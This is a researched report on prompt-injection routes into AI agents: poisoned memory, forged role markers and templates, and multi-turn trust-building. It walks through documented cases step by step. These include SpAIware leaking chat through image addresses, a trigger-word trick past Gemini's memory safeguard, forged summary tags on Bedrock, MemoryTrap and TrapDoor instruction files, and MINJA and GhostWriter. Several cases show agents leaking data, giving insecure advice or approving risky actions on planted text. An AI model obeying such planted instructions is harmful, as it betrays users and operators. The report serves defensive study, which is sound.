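# Memory poisoning, template injection and multi-turn trust-building as routes for prompt injection into AI agents

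## How an agent's prompt is assembled and where outside text enters it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a language model. The attacker plants text, called a payload, that makes the model follow instructions its user or operator never gave. The attack can do the most harm against agents, which are language models that call tools and act on a user's behalf over several steps. An agent that obeys a planted instruction may send away money or files, not just write a bad answer as a chatbot would.

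Many defences check one message or document at a time, and three routes for prompt injection tend to get past them. An attacker can plant text that the agent stores and recalls weeks later. He can also imitate or alter the template and sources that software uses to build the agent's prompt, or spread the pressure over many messages, none of which is alarming on its own. All three routes exploit how software assembles the prompt.

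An AI office assistant might have access to a mailbox, a shared folder and a bank account. Its user could ask it to summarise the latest email from their printing supplier and pay the invoice in it.

### What the model receives

The model always receives that sentence as one part of a context window, which is all the text it gets when it produces its next output. The software around the model, which engineers call a harness, fills this window first. For the invoice, the harness might add text in this order.

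| Part of the window | In the invoice example | Who can influence the text |
|---|---|---|
| System text | What the assistant is for, which tools it may call, a payment limit | The company that runs the assistant |
| Recalled memories | The user pays suppliers from the business account | Whoever wrote anything the assistant read in earlier sessions |
| Retrieved documents | The supplier's entry in the shared folder, with bank details | Anyone who can edit the folder |
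| The user's request | Summarise the email, pay the invoice | The user |
| Tool output | The email and its invoice | The supplier, or anyone who can send mail to that address |

The tool output comes last because it does not exist when the model first runs. The model's first output is a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the mailbox tool. The software runs the tool, appends the email to the conversation as a new message and runs the model again on the longer conversation. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, this loop continues until the model produces a message that ends its turn. The model issues the payment on one of these later passes.

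The application, not the model, assigns a role to each message in the conversation. OpenAI lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A chat template, a fixed format with a marker for each speaker's role, then turns the list of messages into one string. The software cuts this string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Formats differ between companies. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of the software around coding agents, notes that OpenAI's interfaces carry tool output as a separate item, while Anthropic's returns it as a marked block inside a user message. In both cases, the model receives a single sequence of tokens.

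Applications often add a template of their own before any of this happens. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer writes fixed text with gaps and the software fills them at run time with the user's words or a retrieved document. For example, a developer might write an instruction to summarise the following text and leave a gap after it. Once the software inserts the supplier's document there, the document's sentences are in the same message as the developer's, and only wording and punctuation distinguish them.

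### Direct and indirect injection

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by how the injected instructions reach the model. In a direct injection, the application's own user types them, while in an indirect injection they arrive in third-party content, such as a web page or a tool result. In the paper's example, a user asks an email assistant to read out the latest message. The message contains a meeting proposal followed by an instruction to forward the entire inbox to an outside address, and the assistant complies.

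In the invoice example, a direct injection would be the user trying to persuade the assistant to exceed the company's payment limit, and the victim would be the operator. An indirect injection would be an instruction in the email to pay somebody else, and the victim would be the user. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025), a study of payloads with forged role markers, assumes an indirect attacker who can change what a tool returns but can't see the user's request or the agent's internal prompt. The attacker has to write the payload without this information and wait for an agent to fetch it.

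### Why the model has no hard boundary

Older kinds of software largely solved a version of this problem. Wallace and colleagues compare the model to an operating system in which every instruction runs with full privileges, and point out that programmers deal with attacks on databases by refusing to treat user input as privileged commands. A language model has no such partition, because the request, the email and the role markers are all tokens in one sequence, and any of them can affect the next output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that doesn't create a hard security boundary.

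Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role markers affect a model's internal state. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening that included the model's written reasoning. With correct markers, the classifier gave the reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrongly wrapped in user markers. In this test, the model's internal state depended on how the text sounded and hardly at all on the markers.

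That case study used one small open model and one conversation, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. A classifier's reading also doesn't show by itself how a model will behave. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they planted fake reasoning in prompts, written in the target model's own style. This got harmful compliance in 61% of attempts, compared with 10% when they rephrased the same arguments to remove that style. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data through ordinary planted commands, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

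### What the instruction hierarchy adds

If a model's architecture has no boundary between trusted and untrusted text, developers can try to add one through training. Wallace and colleagues trained a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system text outranks user text and user text outranks tool output. The model was trained to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones and to behave, as far as possible, as though it had never read the rest. But for web pages and other tool output, it was trained to ignore every instruction.

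OpenAI has since put a developer role between system and user. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the current rule as a procedure that starts with all possible responses and goes through the roles from system down to tool. At each role, it keeps only the responses that satisfy that role's instructions, unless that would leave none, in which case it skips the conflicting instructions. Read literally, this would let an email add a new task whenever no higher-ranking instruction had ruled it out. OpenAI closes that gap in the *Model Spec* by giving tool output and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some.

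Guo and colleagues used training of this kind to raise the average robustness of GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Against people who adjusted their attacks as they went, robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still failed about one time in eight.

The hierarchy also depends on correct labels, and the surrounding software sometimes gets them wrong. He and colleagues gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a file containing a request to start a server that openly accepted remote commands. The agent inspected the server and refused. They then changed the file to request that the agent delegate the job to a subagent. The harness passed the delegated text to the subagent as a user message, and the subagent started the server. In a second run, they switched on an automatic reviewer, which rated the action high risk but allowed it on the ground that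 the user had approved it. Neither the subagent nor the reviewer disobeyed the hierarchy, because the text from the file had been given the user's authority by the time they acted on it.

Ranking instructions does not remove a further difficulty with the invoice. The user legitimately delegated the payment to the assistant, which has to take the amount and account number from the email. A model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would still pay a fraudster whose invoice contained no instructions and only listed his own account.

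### How memory gets written and recalled

A session is one continuous conversation or task with its own context window, and the window goes when the session ends. What survives is the memory store, a set of records that the software keeps and brings back into later windows. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the two steps as

$$M' = M \cup W(U, M)$$

$$y = G(U', R(U', M'))$$

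$M$ is the memory before the session and $M'$ is the memory after it. $U$ is what the user supplies, including the request and any attached document. The memory writer $W$ selects what to keep, so $M'$ is $M$ plus whatever $W$ adds. In a later session, the user sends a new request $U'$, the retrieval step $R$ picks out records, and the model $G$ produces the answer $y$ from $U'$ and those records. An attacker doesn't need to take part in the later session. It's enough that $U$ once included the attacker's document, because $W$ processes all of $U$, not just the words the user typed.

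In ChatGPT, as Pulipaka and colleagues describe it, the model itself saves a memory record by calling a memory tool. With Mem0, a memory system that developers attach to an assistant, a separate manager follows the conversation and selects what to store. The manager works asynchronously, so a defence cannot intervene during the conversation, and the hostile text is already in the material by the time the manager processes it.

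Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sort writes by what sets them off:

- an explicit instruction to remember something
- a standing policy in the system text to save whatever seems relevant
- compaction, where the software condenses a long history because the window is full or the session is over
- the agent's own decision to turn a finished task into a reusable procedure

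Only the explicit instruction has to look like a command. In the other cases, the model selects what to keep, and it may well keep a plain statement that the printing supplier has changed banks.

Methods of recall vary just as much. Some systems use similarity search, which converts the request and each stored record into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and returns the few records closest to the request. Others use a second model to pick the relevant records. Still others load every record into every window, which is how Pulipaka and colleagues characterise ChatGPT. The choice matters to an attacker because similarity search will tend to return a false record about the supplier's bank only when the user mentions the supplier's invoice, whereas loading everything puts it in front of the model each time. Writing, recall and use can each fail independently, so Pulipaka and colleagues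 measure a separate rate for each.

A recalled record's rank also depends on where it is placed in the window. Dash and colleagues compared two agent systems. HERMES copies its persistent memory into the system prompt when a session starts, while OpenClaw leaves memory outside the window until the agent calls a search tool. The same false record about the supplier would therefore be among the highest-ranking text in HERMES but arrive as a tool result in OpenClaw. If the record originally came from a stranger's web page, HERMES has moved it from the bottom of the hierarchy to the top. Neither system keeps robust information about where a record came from.

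### Where the three routes enter

A single-turn filter judges each message or document by itself. It might be a classifier that scores incoming email for signs of injection, or a second model that scans a document before the agent reads it. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection defences on payloads aimed at memory. The most accurate off the shelf was PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its judge. It detected 84.44% of the payloads with recognisable attack patterns, but 42.50% of those that read like ordinary facts or records.

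An agent's memory can bring outside text into a prompt long after the agent first read it. Suppose that three weeks before the invoice arrives, the user had the assistant summarise a trade newsletter, and one sentence in it gave a new bank account for the printing supplier. The filter checked the newsletter when no payment was under way, and the sentence contained no command. On the day of the payment, the email and the request are both clean. The assistant retrieves the wrong account number from its own memory, which a filter on incoming messages and documents does not check.

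**Template and sources.** The attacker can also target the way the context window is assembled. The email can carry forged role markers that make part of a tool result look like a message from the user. The filter receives this odd-looking text, so it has a chance to catch it. If the attacker tampers with the template file instead, the filter doesn't receive the change, because a template file isn't a message. The attacker can also edit the supplier's entry in the shared folder, which is a grounding source, meaning a collection from which the agent takes facts for its answer. The filter then receives a normal-looking supplier record with one wrong number, which it could detect only if it had the correct number.

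An attacker can build an assistant's trust over several messages. He might ask it to confirm an order, then introduce a colleague who handles billing, then mention a few messages later that this colleague will be sending revised payment details, which soon arrive. Each message looks ordinary by itself, so a filter that checks messages one at a time passes them all. The last message is dangerous because of what the assistant has already accepted, and the filter isn't given that history.

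### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, but researchers define success differently. Chang and colleagues count an attack only if the agent carries out every step of the injected task. Dash and colleagues use the same name for the share of attempts in which the planted instruction ends up in memory, whether or not the agent acts on it. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attack web-browsing agents with fake pop-ups in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. They count separately how often the agent lands on the attacker's page, interacts with it, and completes the harmful act. The first count alone would not distinguish an assistant that opens a fraudulent payment page from one that sends the money.

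Who is attacking matters even more than where the line falls. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence it faces, unlike a fixed list of payloads that predates the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. Attack success against most of the defences was originally reported as near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Zhang and colleagues found much the same on the web. Their attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its internals, and could revise the pop-up over up to ten rounds of feedback. Agents completed the harmful act in about 92% of cases on average.

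Ten rounds of feedback may be more than a real attacker would get from the target, since a stranger who emails a false invoice to a company can't watch its assistant fail nine times first. Nasr and colleagues justify giving the attacker such advantages by the convention in computer security, which assumes that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, so that a test measures the defence rather than the attacker's resources. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of a commercial product, and Zhang and colleagues found that pop-ups tuned against one agent could also work on others with no further tuning.

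## Poisoned memory in deployed assistants, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free and paid accounts that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). A researcher had attacked it by May, before the wider release. Most of the known attacks on assistants' memory since then are demonstrations, in which a researcher plants the text, also acts as the victim, and reports the result to the vendor. In 2026, investigators also found people poisoning the memory of strangers' assistants for gain, and the first they caught were ordinary businesses.

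### SpAIware in ChatGPT

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported to OpenAI in May 2024 that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. When a user had ChatGPT read the page, the model called its memory tool and saved what the attacker had written. According to *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security issue. By then he had publicly discussed only misinformation and scams, where ChatGPT repeats an attacker's falsehoods in later conversations. In June he sent OpenAI a version that stored a standing instruction to leak everything the user typed.

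The leak relied on a known trick with images. When a reply includes an image from the web, the app requests it from the server that hosts it, and the request contains the image's full address. The planted memory made ChatGPT add an image to its replies, with the user's words appended to an address on the attacker's server. When the app tried to load the image, which could be invisible, it sent those words to the attacker.

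Rehberger had reported this trick in April 2023, and OpenAI partly fixed it that December by checking whether an address was safe to display. But the check ran on the user's device, so each app had to apply it separately. The web version applied it, but the iPhone app did not, and the macOS and Android apps released in 2024 also lacked it.

Before ChatGPT had memory, a leak of this kind ended with the conversation. SpAIware needed the user to open a malicious page or document only once. It needed no trigger after that, because ChatGPT loads its stored memories into every new conversation. In Rehberger's demonstration on the macOS app, the attacker's server kept receiving the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies in later chats. He adds that an attacker could technically use the same connection to send the assistant new instructions.

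Rehberger's payload stopped working in July, and he found another that worked. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024 by closing the image channel, and Rehberger presented the attack at a security conference on September 20. A web page or document could still make ChatGPT store any memory the attacker chose, so a false record about a supplier's bank account would have been as easy to plant after the update as before.

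Google tried to stop poisoned memories from being saved by having its Gemini assistant refuse to call the memory tool on instructions in a document it is processing. Schneider's *Memory poisoning in AI agents* (2026) describes how Rehberger got past this too. Rehberger's document contained an instruction to save a certain memory if the user later said a word such as "yes" or "sure". Gemini saved nothing while it summarised the document, but the instruction stayed in the context window. When the user said "yes" to something else, Gemini treated this as the user's own request and stored the memory.

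Google rated the impact as low because the attack needs the user to say a trigger word. Schneider objects that these words come up in nearly every conversation, which seems right. However, Gemini also displays a short notice whenever it saves something, so an attentive user has a chance to delete the record.

### A travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock

*When AI Remembers Too Much* describes an attack by Royce Lu and Jay Chen on an agent whose memory consists of automatic session summaries. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the paper on 9 October 2025. Lu and Chen built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial platform for making agents. It could book and cancel trips and read web pages, and it used one of Amazon's own models with the platform's default prompts.

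When a session on this platform ends, the software sends the whole conversation, including the text of every page the assistant fetched, to a model and asks for a summary of the user's goals and the assistant's actions. The default prompt for this summary includes an instruction never to forget any detail. The software then adds the summary to the system text of that user's later sessions. Developers can set it to keep summaries for up to 365 days.

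The researchers' page listed American national parks and their nearest airports, with a hidden payload underneath. The platform wraps the conversation in a pair of tags before it asks for a summary, and the payload forged these tags. It had three parts:

- The first part closed the conversation early, with a forged end tag after the harmless page content.
- The second part contained the attacker's command. Because it stood outside the tags, the model was likely to read it as part of the platform's own instructions for the summary.
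- The third part opened a new, invented conversation in which a user and an assistant went over the same command, to make the summariser more likely to include it.

The victim noticed nothing when the assistant read the page. The payload was addressed to the summariser, so the assistant just answered the question about parks. After the session, the summariser copied the command into memory under a made-up topic heading. When the victim came back several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking, then put the details into a web address on the attacker's server and opened it with its page-reading tool.

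Amazon's representatives replied that customers can easily prevent this by turning on Bedrock's Guardrails, a set of filters with a policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 had left Guardrails off. Its researchers agree that Guardrails and a default step that screens user input would mitigate the attack they showed, and they do not consider the attack a vulnerability in Bedrock. But they report no results with either protection on, against this attack or an adaptive one, and no success rate without them.

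The demonstration shows that an outsider with no access to the system can get a command into its most trusted text. The attacker needed one web page and a victim willing to paste a link. But the victim was using a test assistant with its main protections off, so the demonstration is weaker evidence about deployed products than SpAIware, in which Rehberger attacked the application that OpenAI's customers were using.

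### AI Recommendation Poisoning

Microsoft (2026) published the first of these findings from real-world use. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries such as finance, health and legal services.

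The method depends on links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, a feature most major assistants offer. Companies put these links behind buttons on their websites that offered to summarise an article with AI, and some links also went out by email. Each prompt contained a request for a summary, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the first place to go on some subject in future conversations. The more aggressive prompts also included paragraphs of sales copy for the assistant to remember.

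Putting the prompt in a link gives the attacker an advantage over poisoning a web page. The software passes the prompt to the model as a user message, so the payload has the user's authority from the start, even though the user only clicked a button that appeared to do something else. The instruction hierarchy doesn't help, just as it didn't help with the coding subagent whose instructions came from a file.

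A stored record of this kind would take effect when the user later asked for a recommendation. In a fictional example from Microsoft, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider on the advice of a poisoned assistant. Microsoft's researchers also used a made-up website to show that one click could get the site listed as a trusted source in an assistant's memory. For the 31 real companies, Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the record or whether anyone received a worse recommendation. It notes that success varied between assistants and over time.

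The companies didn't need much skill. Microsoft traced the trend to ready-made tools, including CiteMET, a free software package that supplies code for the buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get a place in AI memory. Microsoft compares the practice to search manipulation and adware.

Microsoft responded by adding protections to its Copilot assistant. These include filters for known injection patterns, measures to separate user instructions from outside content, and a page where users can view and delete saved memories. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. It also published search queries that help a company's security staff find such links in email and chat messages by looking for words such as "remember" and "trusted source".

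A single-turn filter could catch most of these prompts, since every one of them openly asked the assistant to remember something. But users make such requests too, so a filter on their messages can't block the word "remember" without disabling the memory feature. The filter has to know whether a message came from a link or was typed by the user.

The damage could also go beyond biased shopping advice. Many of the sites had comment sections or forums, and Microsoft's researchers worry that an assistant that has learned to trust a site will also trust what strangers post there. They observed no case of this, but it would let a fraudster exploit a memory planted by a legitimate company.

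### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

In an attack they named MemoryTrap, Cisco researchers targeted Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, through the software packages it installs. Claude Code keeps notes about each project in memory files on the user's computer. The version they tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files directly into the system prompt, much as HERMES does with its persistent memory. By April 2026, the researchers had published the attack and Anthropic had changed the product.

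The attack starts when a developer downloads a project from a stranger and asks Claude Code to set it up. The agent finds that the project needs packages from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, and offers to install them. The developer approves. An npm package can run its own program during installation, and this one overwrites the memory file of every project on the machine. It also changes a global settings file so that a script runs before each user prompt and adds its output to the context window. Finally, it changes the user's command-line settings so that Claude Code turns its memory back on at every launch, even if the user has disabled it.

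In the first test, the planted memory was a harmless instruction to begin each reply with a certain phrase, and Claude Code obeyed it on every prompt. The researchers then planted bad security practices, worded as project requirements, and asked where to store an API key, a password that programs use. The agent recommended writing the key into a source file that the developer would share with everyone on the project. It advised against the usual safe places, gave no warning and offered to create the files.

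The poison therefore reached every project and session on one computer and survived restarts. Idan Habler, one of the researchers, has since argued that a single poisoned record can also pass to other users and to subagents wherever systems share context, in an April 2026 interview with Help Net Security titled *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*. That may well be true, but the published MemoryTrap demonstration involved one user's machine.

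Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 but defended much of the original design. It considers the user of a machine fully trusted, along with programs that run with the user's permissions, and it intentionally allows those programs to change settings and memories. Under this approach, users have to vet the packages they install.

This position has considerable merit. An attacker whose program already runs on a developer's computer could steal the API key directly, without corrupting the assistant's advice. But poisoning the assistant's memory makes the attack more persistent and harder to recognize. Even if the developer deletes the suspicious project the next day, the notes remain in other folders. The bad advice then comes from an assistant the developer trusts, and it may end up in software used by other people.

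Anthropic's change lowers the rank of a poisoned memory but doesn't prevent it from being written. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post for OWASP, a non-profit group that catalogues software risks, Habler calls the change the right fix for the attack path Cisco found and asks how many other tools still trust their stored context by default. Anthropic also still allows programs running as the user to edit settings, so an attacker who can run such a program can still use the script that runs before each prompt.

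### TrapDoor and planted instruction files

Criminals have used the same entry point. In May 2026 the security company Socket reported TrapDoor, a set of malicious packages in the public collections for JavaScript, Python and Rust. The packages mainly stole passwords and access tokens. Notebookcheck reports that TrapDoor also planted instruction files in code repositories, under the names that the coding assistants Cursor and Claude Code look for. The instructions were written in zero-width characters, which are invisible to a person but readable by a model. They described a routine security scan that would have sent the machine's secrets to the attacker if an assistant had run it.

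Developers are supposed to write an agent's instruction files, whereas a memory writer decides what goes into a memory store. This makes little difference to the model, because the software loads an instruction file in session after session, just as it would a memory. Socket's median time to detect a TrapDoor package was about five and a half minutes, but taking a package down leaves the instruction files in place in repositories it has already reached.

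TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a similar file found on the computer of a Forever Security customer. It was in the downloads folder, under a filename that coding agents recognize as holding standing instructions. The file was disguised as engineering notes and contained instructions to install an old piece of malware and send off the user's session tokens. Forever Security could not establish how the file got there, but assumes that a compromised website dropped it, since browsers save some kinds of file without asking. Its researchers reproduced the attack with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and say that neither vendor has a bug to patch because agents are supposed to follow such files. They advise never starting an agent in the downloads folder.

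Both cases are attacks in the wild with criminal payloads, but the evidence that they did harm is thin. Forever Security says it stopped the attack in its case before any meaningful damage, and the account of TrapDoor establishes what the attackers planted but not whether an assistant obeyed it.

### Forcepoint's simulated travel assistant

Press coverage in the summer of 2026 made the threat sound more advanced than the evidence suggested. On 9 August, TechRadar published *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, with a headline adding that agents could retain these facts for months. The article was about a threat model from the security company Forcepoint. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a hypothetical case in which a company's assistant finds a travel advisory while browsing the web. Hidden text at the bottom names a fake firm as the official provider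 for emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the firm.

Faizan describes the accompanying program as a simplified simulation, and it contains no language model. The part that stands in for the memory writer looks for three phrases that also appear in the attacker's page, and the "vulnerable agent" pastes whatever was saved into a ready-made sentence, so the attack is almost certain to succeed. The program makes the mechanism easy to follow, but it does not measure how often a real assistant would save such a sentence or act on it.

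As a defence, Faizan proposes that software score each new record for risk before storing it. A record would gain points for an unknown source, a request that concerns future behaviour, a new outside contact or a conflict with an existing record. Changes to payment details would add points whatever their source. The software would hold a risky record until the user confirmed it. For the false bank account in the trade newsletter, the conflict with the account on file would count for more than any suspicious wording.

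The scoring in the simulation is much cruder. An unconfirmed record gets 25 points, a word such as "vendor" or "support" adds 25 more, and the agent refuses to use any record that reaches 50. The agent would reject an accurate note about the printing vendor along with the fake one. Faizan doesn't test the scheme on real memories, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

### Whether attackers use the technique yet

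Later in 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most examples came from security researchers. He concluded that organisations had time to prepare.

Microsoft had by then found 31 companies attempting memory poisoning on their own readers. Kasabji's remark can be true only if "attackers" means criminals, which is probably how a threat analyst would use the word. The companies wanted customers, and a user who looked at the assistant's input box could read the prompt that the link had put there. But they hid a request to alter the user's assistant behind a button for something else, which is prompt injection whoever does it. A security team would be wrong to take Kasabji's remark to mean that nobody was doing this outside a laboratory.

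The extent of commercial use is less clear. Microsoft calls the technique widespread, but 50 distinct prompts in two months seems small, and Microsoft doesn't say how many messages it searched. The count excludes website buttons whose links nobody emailed, and it doesn't measure how often attempts worked.

TrapDoor and the file in the downloads folder show that criminals already plant text in instruction files to control agents in later sessions. In no known case has a criminal put a false record into a stranger's memory store and made money from it, so Kasabji may be right on this narrower point.

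The absence of known cases of this kind is weak evidence that none have occurred, because nobody has a good way to find them. Microsoft searched for links to assistants that contained telltale words, so its search would miss a newsletter with one false account number. Kasabji himself points out that a poisoned memory may leave no malware or stolen password for security tools to detect. A victim who discovers the false record may still not know where it came from. Schneider gives the example of an agent that has stored summaries of emails for weeks without noting their sources. When it starts to misbehave, the company may be unable to determine which email was responsible, and may never learn that it was attacked.

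## What access an attacker needs to write to an agent's memory

Early academic attacks on agent memory assumed that the attacker had far more access than SpAIware needed. The best known is AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024). *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) points out that AgentPoison assumes the attacker can insert or change records in the memory store directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that each planted record pairs a trigger phrase with a harmful response. When a later request contains the trigger, the agent retrieves those records as examples and imitates them.

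The attacker in AgentPoison must be able to edit the agent's memory store and also get the trigger into someone else's request. Someone who can edit a company's database can also do plenty of damage without an agent, so AgentPoison is mainly evidence that bad records can steer an agent once they are in memory. Researchers have since tried to plant such records with less access, first with an ordinary user's account and then with a single email.

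### An ordinary account on a shared agent

Dong and colleagues designed MINJA, an attack that works entirely through requests to the agent. They assume that all users share one memory store, and that the agent saves past requests with the reasoning it used to answer them. For each new request, the agent retrieves the most similar past ones and uses them as worked examples.

Suppose hospital staff share an agent that looks up patient records, and an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. He asks an ordinary question about A and adds a note claiming that A's data has moved to B's file. The agent reasons from the note that it should look under B, and does so. It then saves the question, the note and the reasoning to memory. The attacker's goal is to store the reasoning steps that lead from A to B.

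But the note makes this record unlike any question a doctor would ask, so similarity search may fail to retrieve it. The attacker therefore asks again with the last part of the note removed. The agent retrieves its earlier answer as an example and repeats the linking steps, although the new question prompts it less strongly to do so. The attacker keeps shortening the note until it is gone, and the agent then saves an ordinary question about patient A, followed by reasoning that leads to patient B's file.

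When a doctor later asks about patient A, this record is among the closest matches, and the agent follows the example. The question in the record is harmless, and the error is in the agent's own reasoning, which a filter on users' messages doesn't check.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on three kinds of agent in six settings, and ran nine experiments with different targets in each setting. In each experiment, they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions at random with 30 or 50 harmless ones, then asked new questions about the victim.

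| Agent and model | What the attacker swaps | Write rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records (MIMIC-III data), GPT-4 | One patient for another | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records (eICU data), GPT-4 | One drug for another | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Web shopping, GPT-4 | One product for another | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Web shopping, GPT-4o | One product for another | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 | A wrong answer for the right one | 100% | 68.9% |
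| Multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o | A wrong answer for the right one | 100% | 68.9% |

MINJA's write rate averages 98.2% and its attack success rate averages 76.8%. Later papers tend to report these rates as above 95% and above 70%. The write rate is above 95% in all six settings, but the attack success rate is above 70% in only three.

The write rate is also less impressive than it looks, because these agents barely filtered what they saved to memory. The health-record and multiple-choice agents saved every interaction, and the shopping agent saved those that satisfied the user, who was the attacker. The write rate therefore measures how often an attack question made the agent produce the reasoning the attacker wanted.

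Filtering the questions worked badly. When Dong and colleagues told GPT-4o exactly what trick to look for, it flagged 131 of 135 attack questions about patients but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. When they told it to flag anything risky, it flagged 53 of the shopping attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about patient records, which would make the agent useless to a hospital.

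Giving each user a separate memory store would be a much simpler defence. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack the victim's account. That's true, but MINJA is alarming because any ordinary user can carry it out, and separate stores would force the attacker to steal an account first.

### How MINJA fares when memory isn't empty

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) object in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that MINJA's results come from idealised conditions. In the MINJA experiments, Dong and colleagues started their health-record agent with four records in memory and the other agents with none, and the harmless questions they mixed in never concerned the victim. A working hospital agent would already have answered many genuine questions, including some about the victim.

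Sunil and colleagues attacked a health-record agent using one pair of patients and 50 wordings of a misleading note. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When they first put six legitimate records in memory, four of them general health questions and two about the victim, success fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama.

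The agent gave its model only the three closest records, and the genuine ones took up some of those places. When Sunil and colleagues let it retrieve ten, success rose again, to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27.27% on Llama. Raising the number of attack questions from two to four made little difference.

They also report that the "injection success rate" on GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% to 26.67%. They attribute the drop to the agent no longer selecting the poisoned records, so the rate seems to measure how often those records are retrieved, not how often they are written to memory. On Llama, the rate stayed close to 100% even as the attack stopped working. The poisoned records apparently still reached the model, which followed the genuine examples instead.

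Sunil and colleagues conclude that such an attack would have great difficulty against a real system with millions of records. Data from Dong and colleagues partly supports this. When they increased the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, success at swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. They suggest that questions about patients are short and similar, so records about other patients crowd out the poisoned ones. But success at swapping drugs fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and the shopping attack's success barely changed.

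The attacker in the newer study was also weaker, asking only two or four questions, whereas Dong and colleagues used 15 per target against health records and repeated each with a progressively shorter note. The agent in the newer study compared requests by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another, while Dong and colleagues' agents compared meanings. One pair of patients is too few to tell how well MINJA would work in a hospital, but the study shows that the headline rates depend heavily on how many genuine records resemble the victim's question. An attacker can respond by asking more questions, but this increases the risk that somebody notices.

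Legitimate records protected the agent better than the defence Sunil and colleagues designed. In that defence, a model gave each new record a trust score, and the agent saved only records with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 records that reached it, including harmless ones, so memory stayed empty. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 records, 54 of them poisoned, and all 82 had perfect scores. A second check at retrieval used the same scores, so it would have let all 82 through.

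### An email or calendar invitation

An attacker with no account on the agent can still email its user. In *Zombie Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues tried to plant memories through web pages that an agent reads while searching. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), Torres, Shrestha and Misra object that this attack needs the agent to store the same payload hundreds of times, which a memory system that removes duplicates would prevent. Their own attack, GhostWriter, uses a single email or calendar invitation.

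In GhostWriter's injection phase, the attacker sends a message to a user whose agent monitors the inbox, and the agent saves the message's contents as part of its normal work. In the paper's example, the email claims that a colleague has a new address. In the activation phase, the user asks the agent to write to that colleague, and the agent retrieves the false address and sends the message to the attacker.

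The attacker can't see the user's requests, but he can guess what they will be about. He sorts a public collection of business emails by topic, picks the topic closest to the request he expects, and rewrites his message until its meaning is close enough to that topic. This makes similarity search more likely to return the message.

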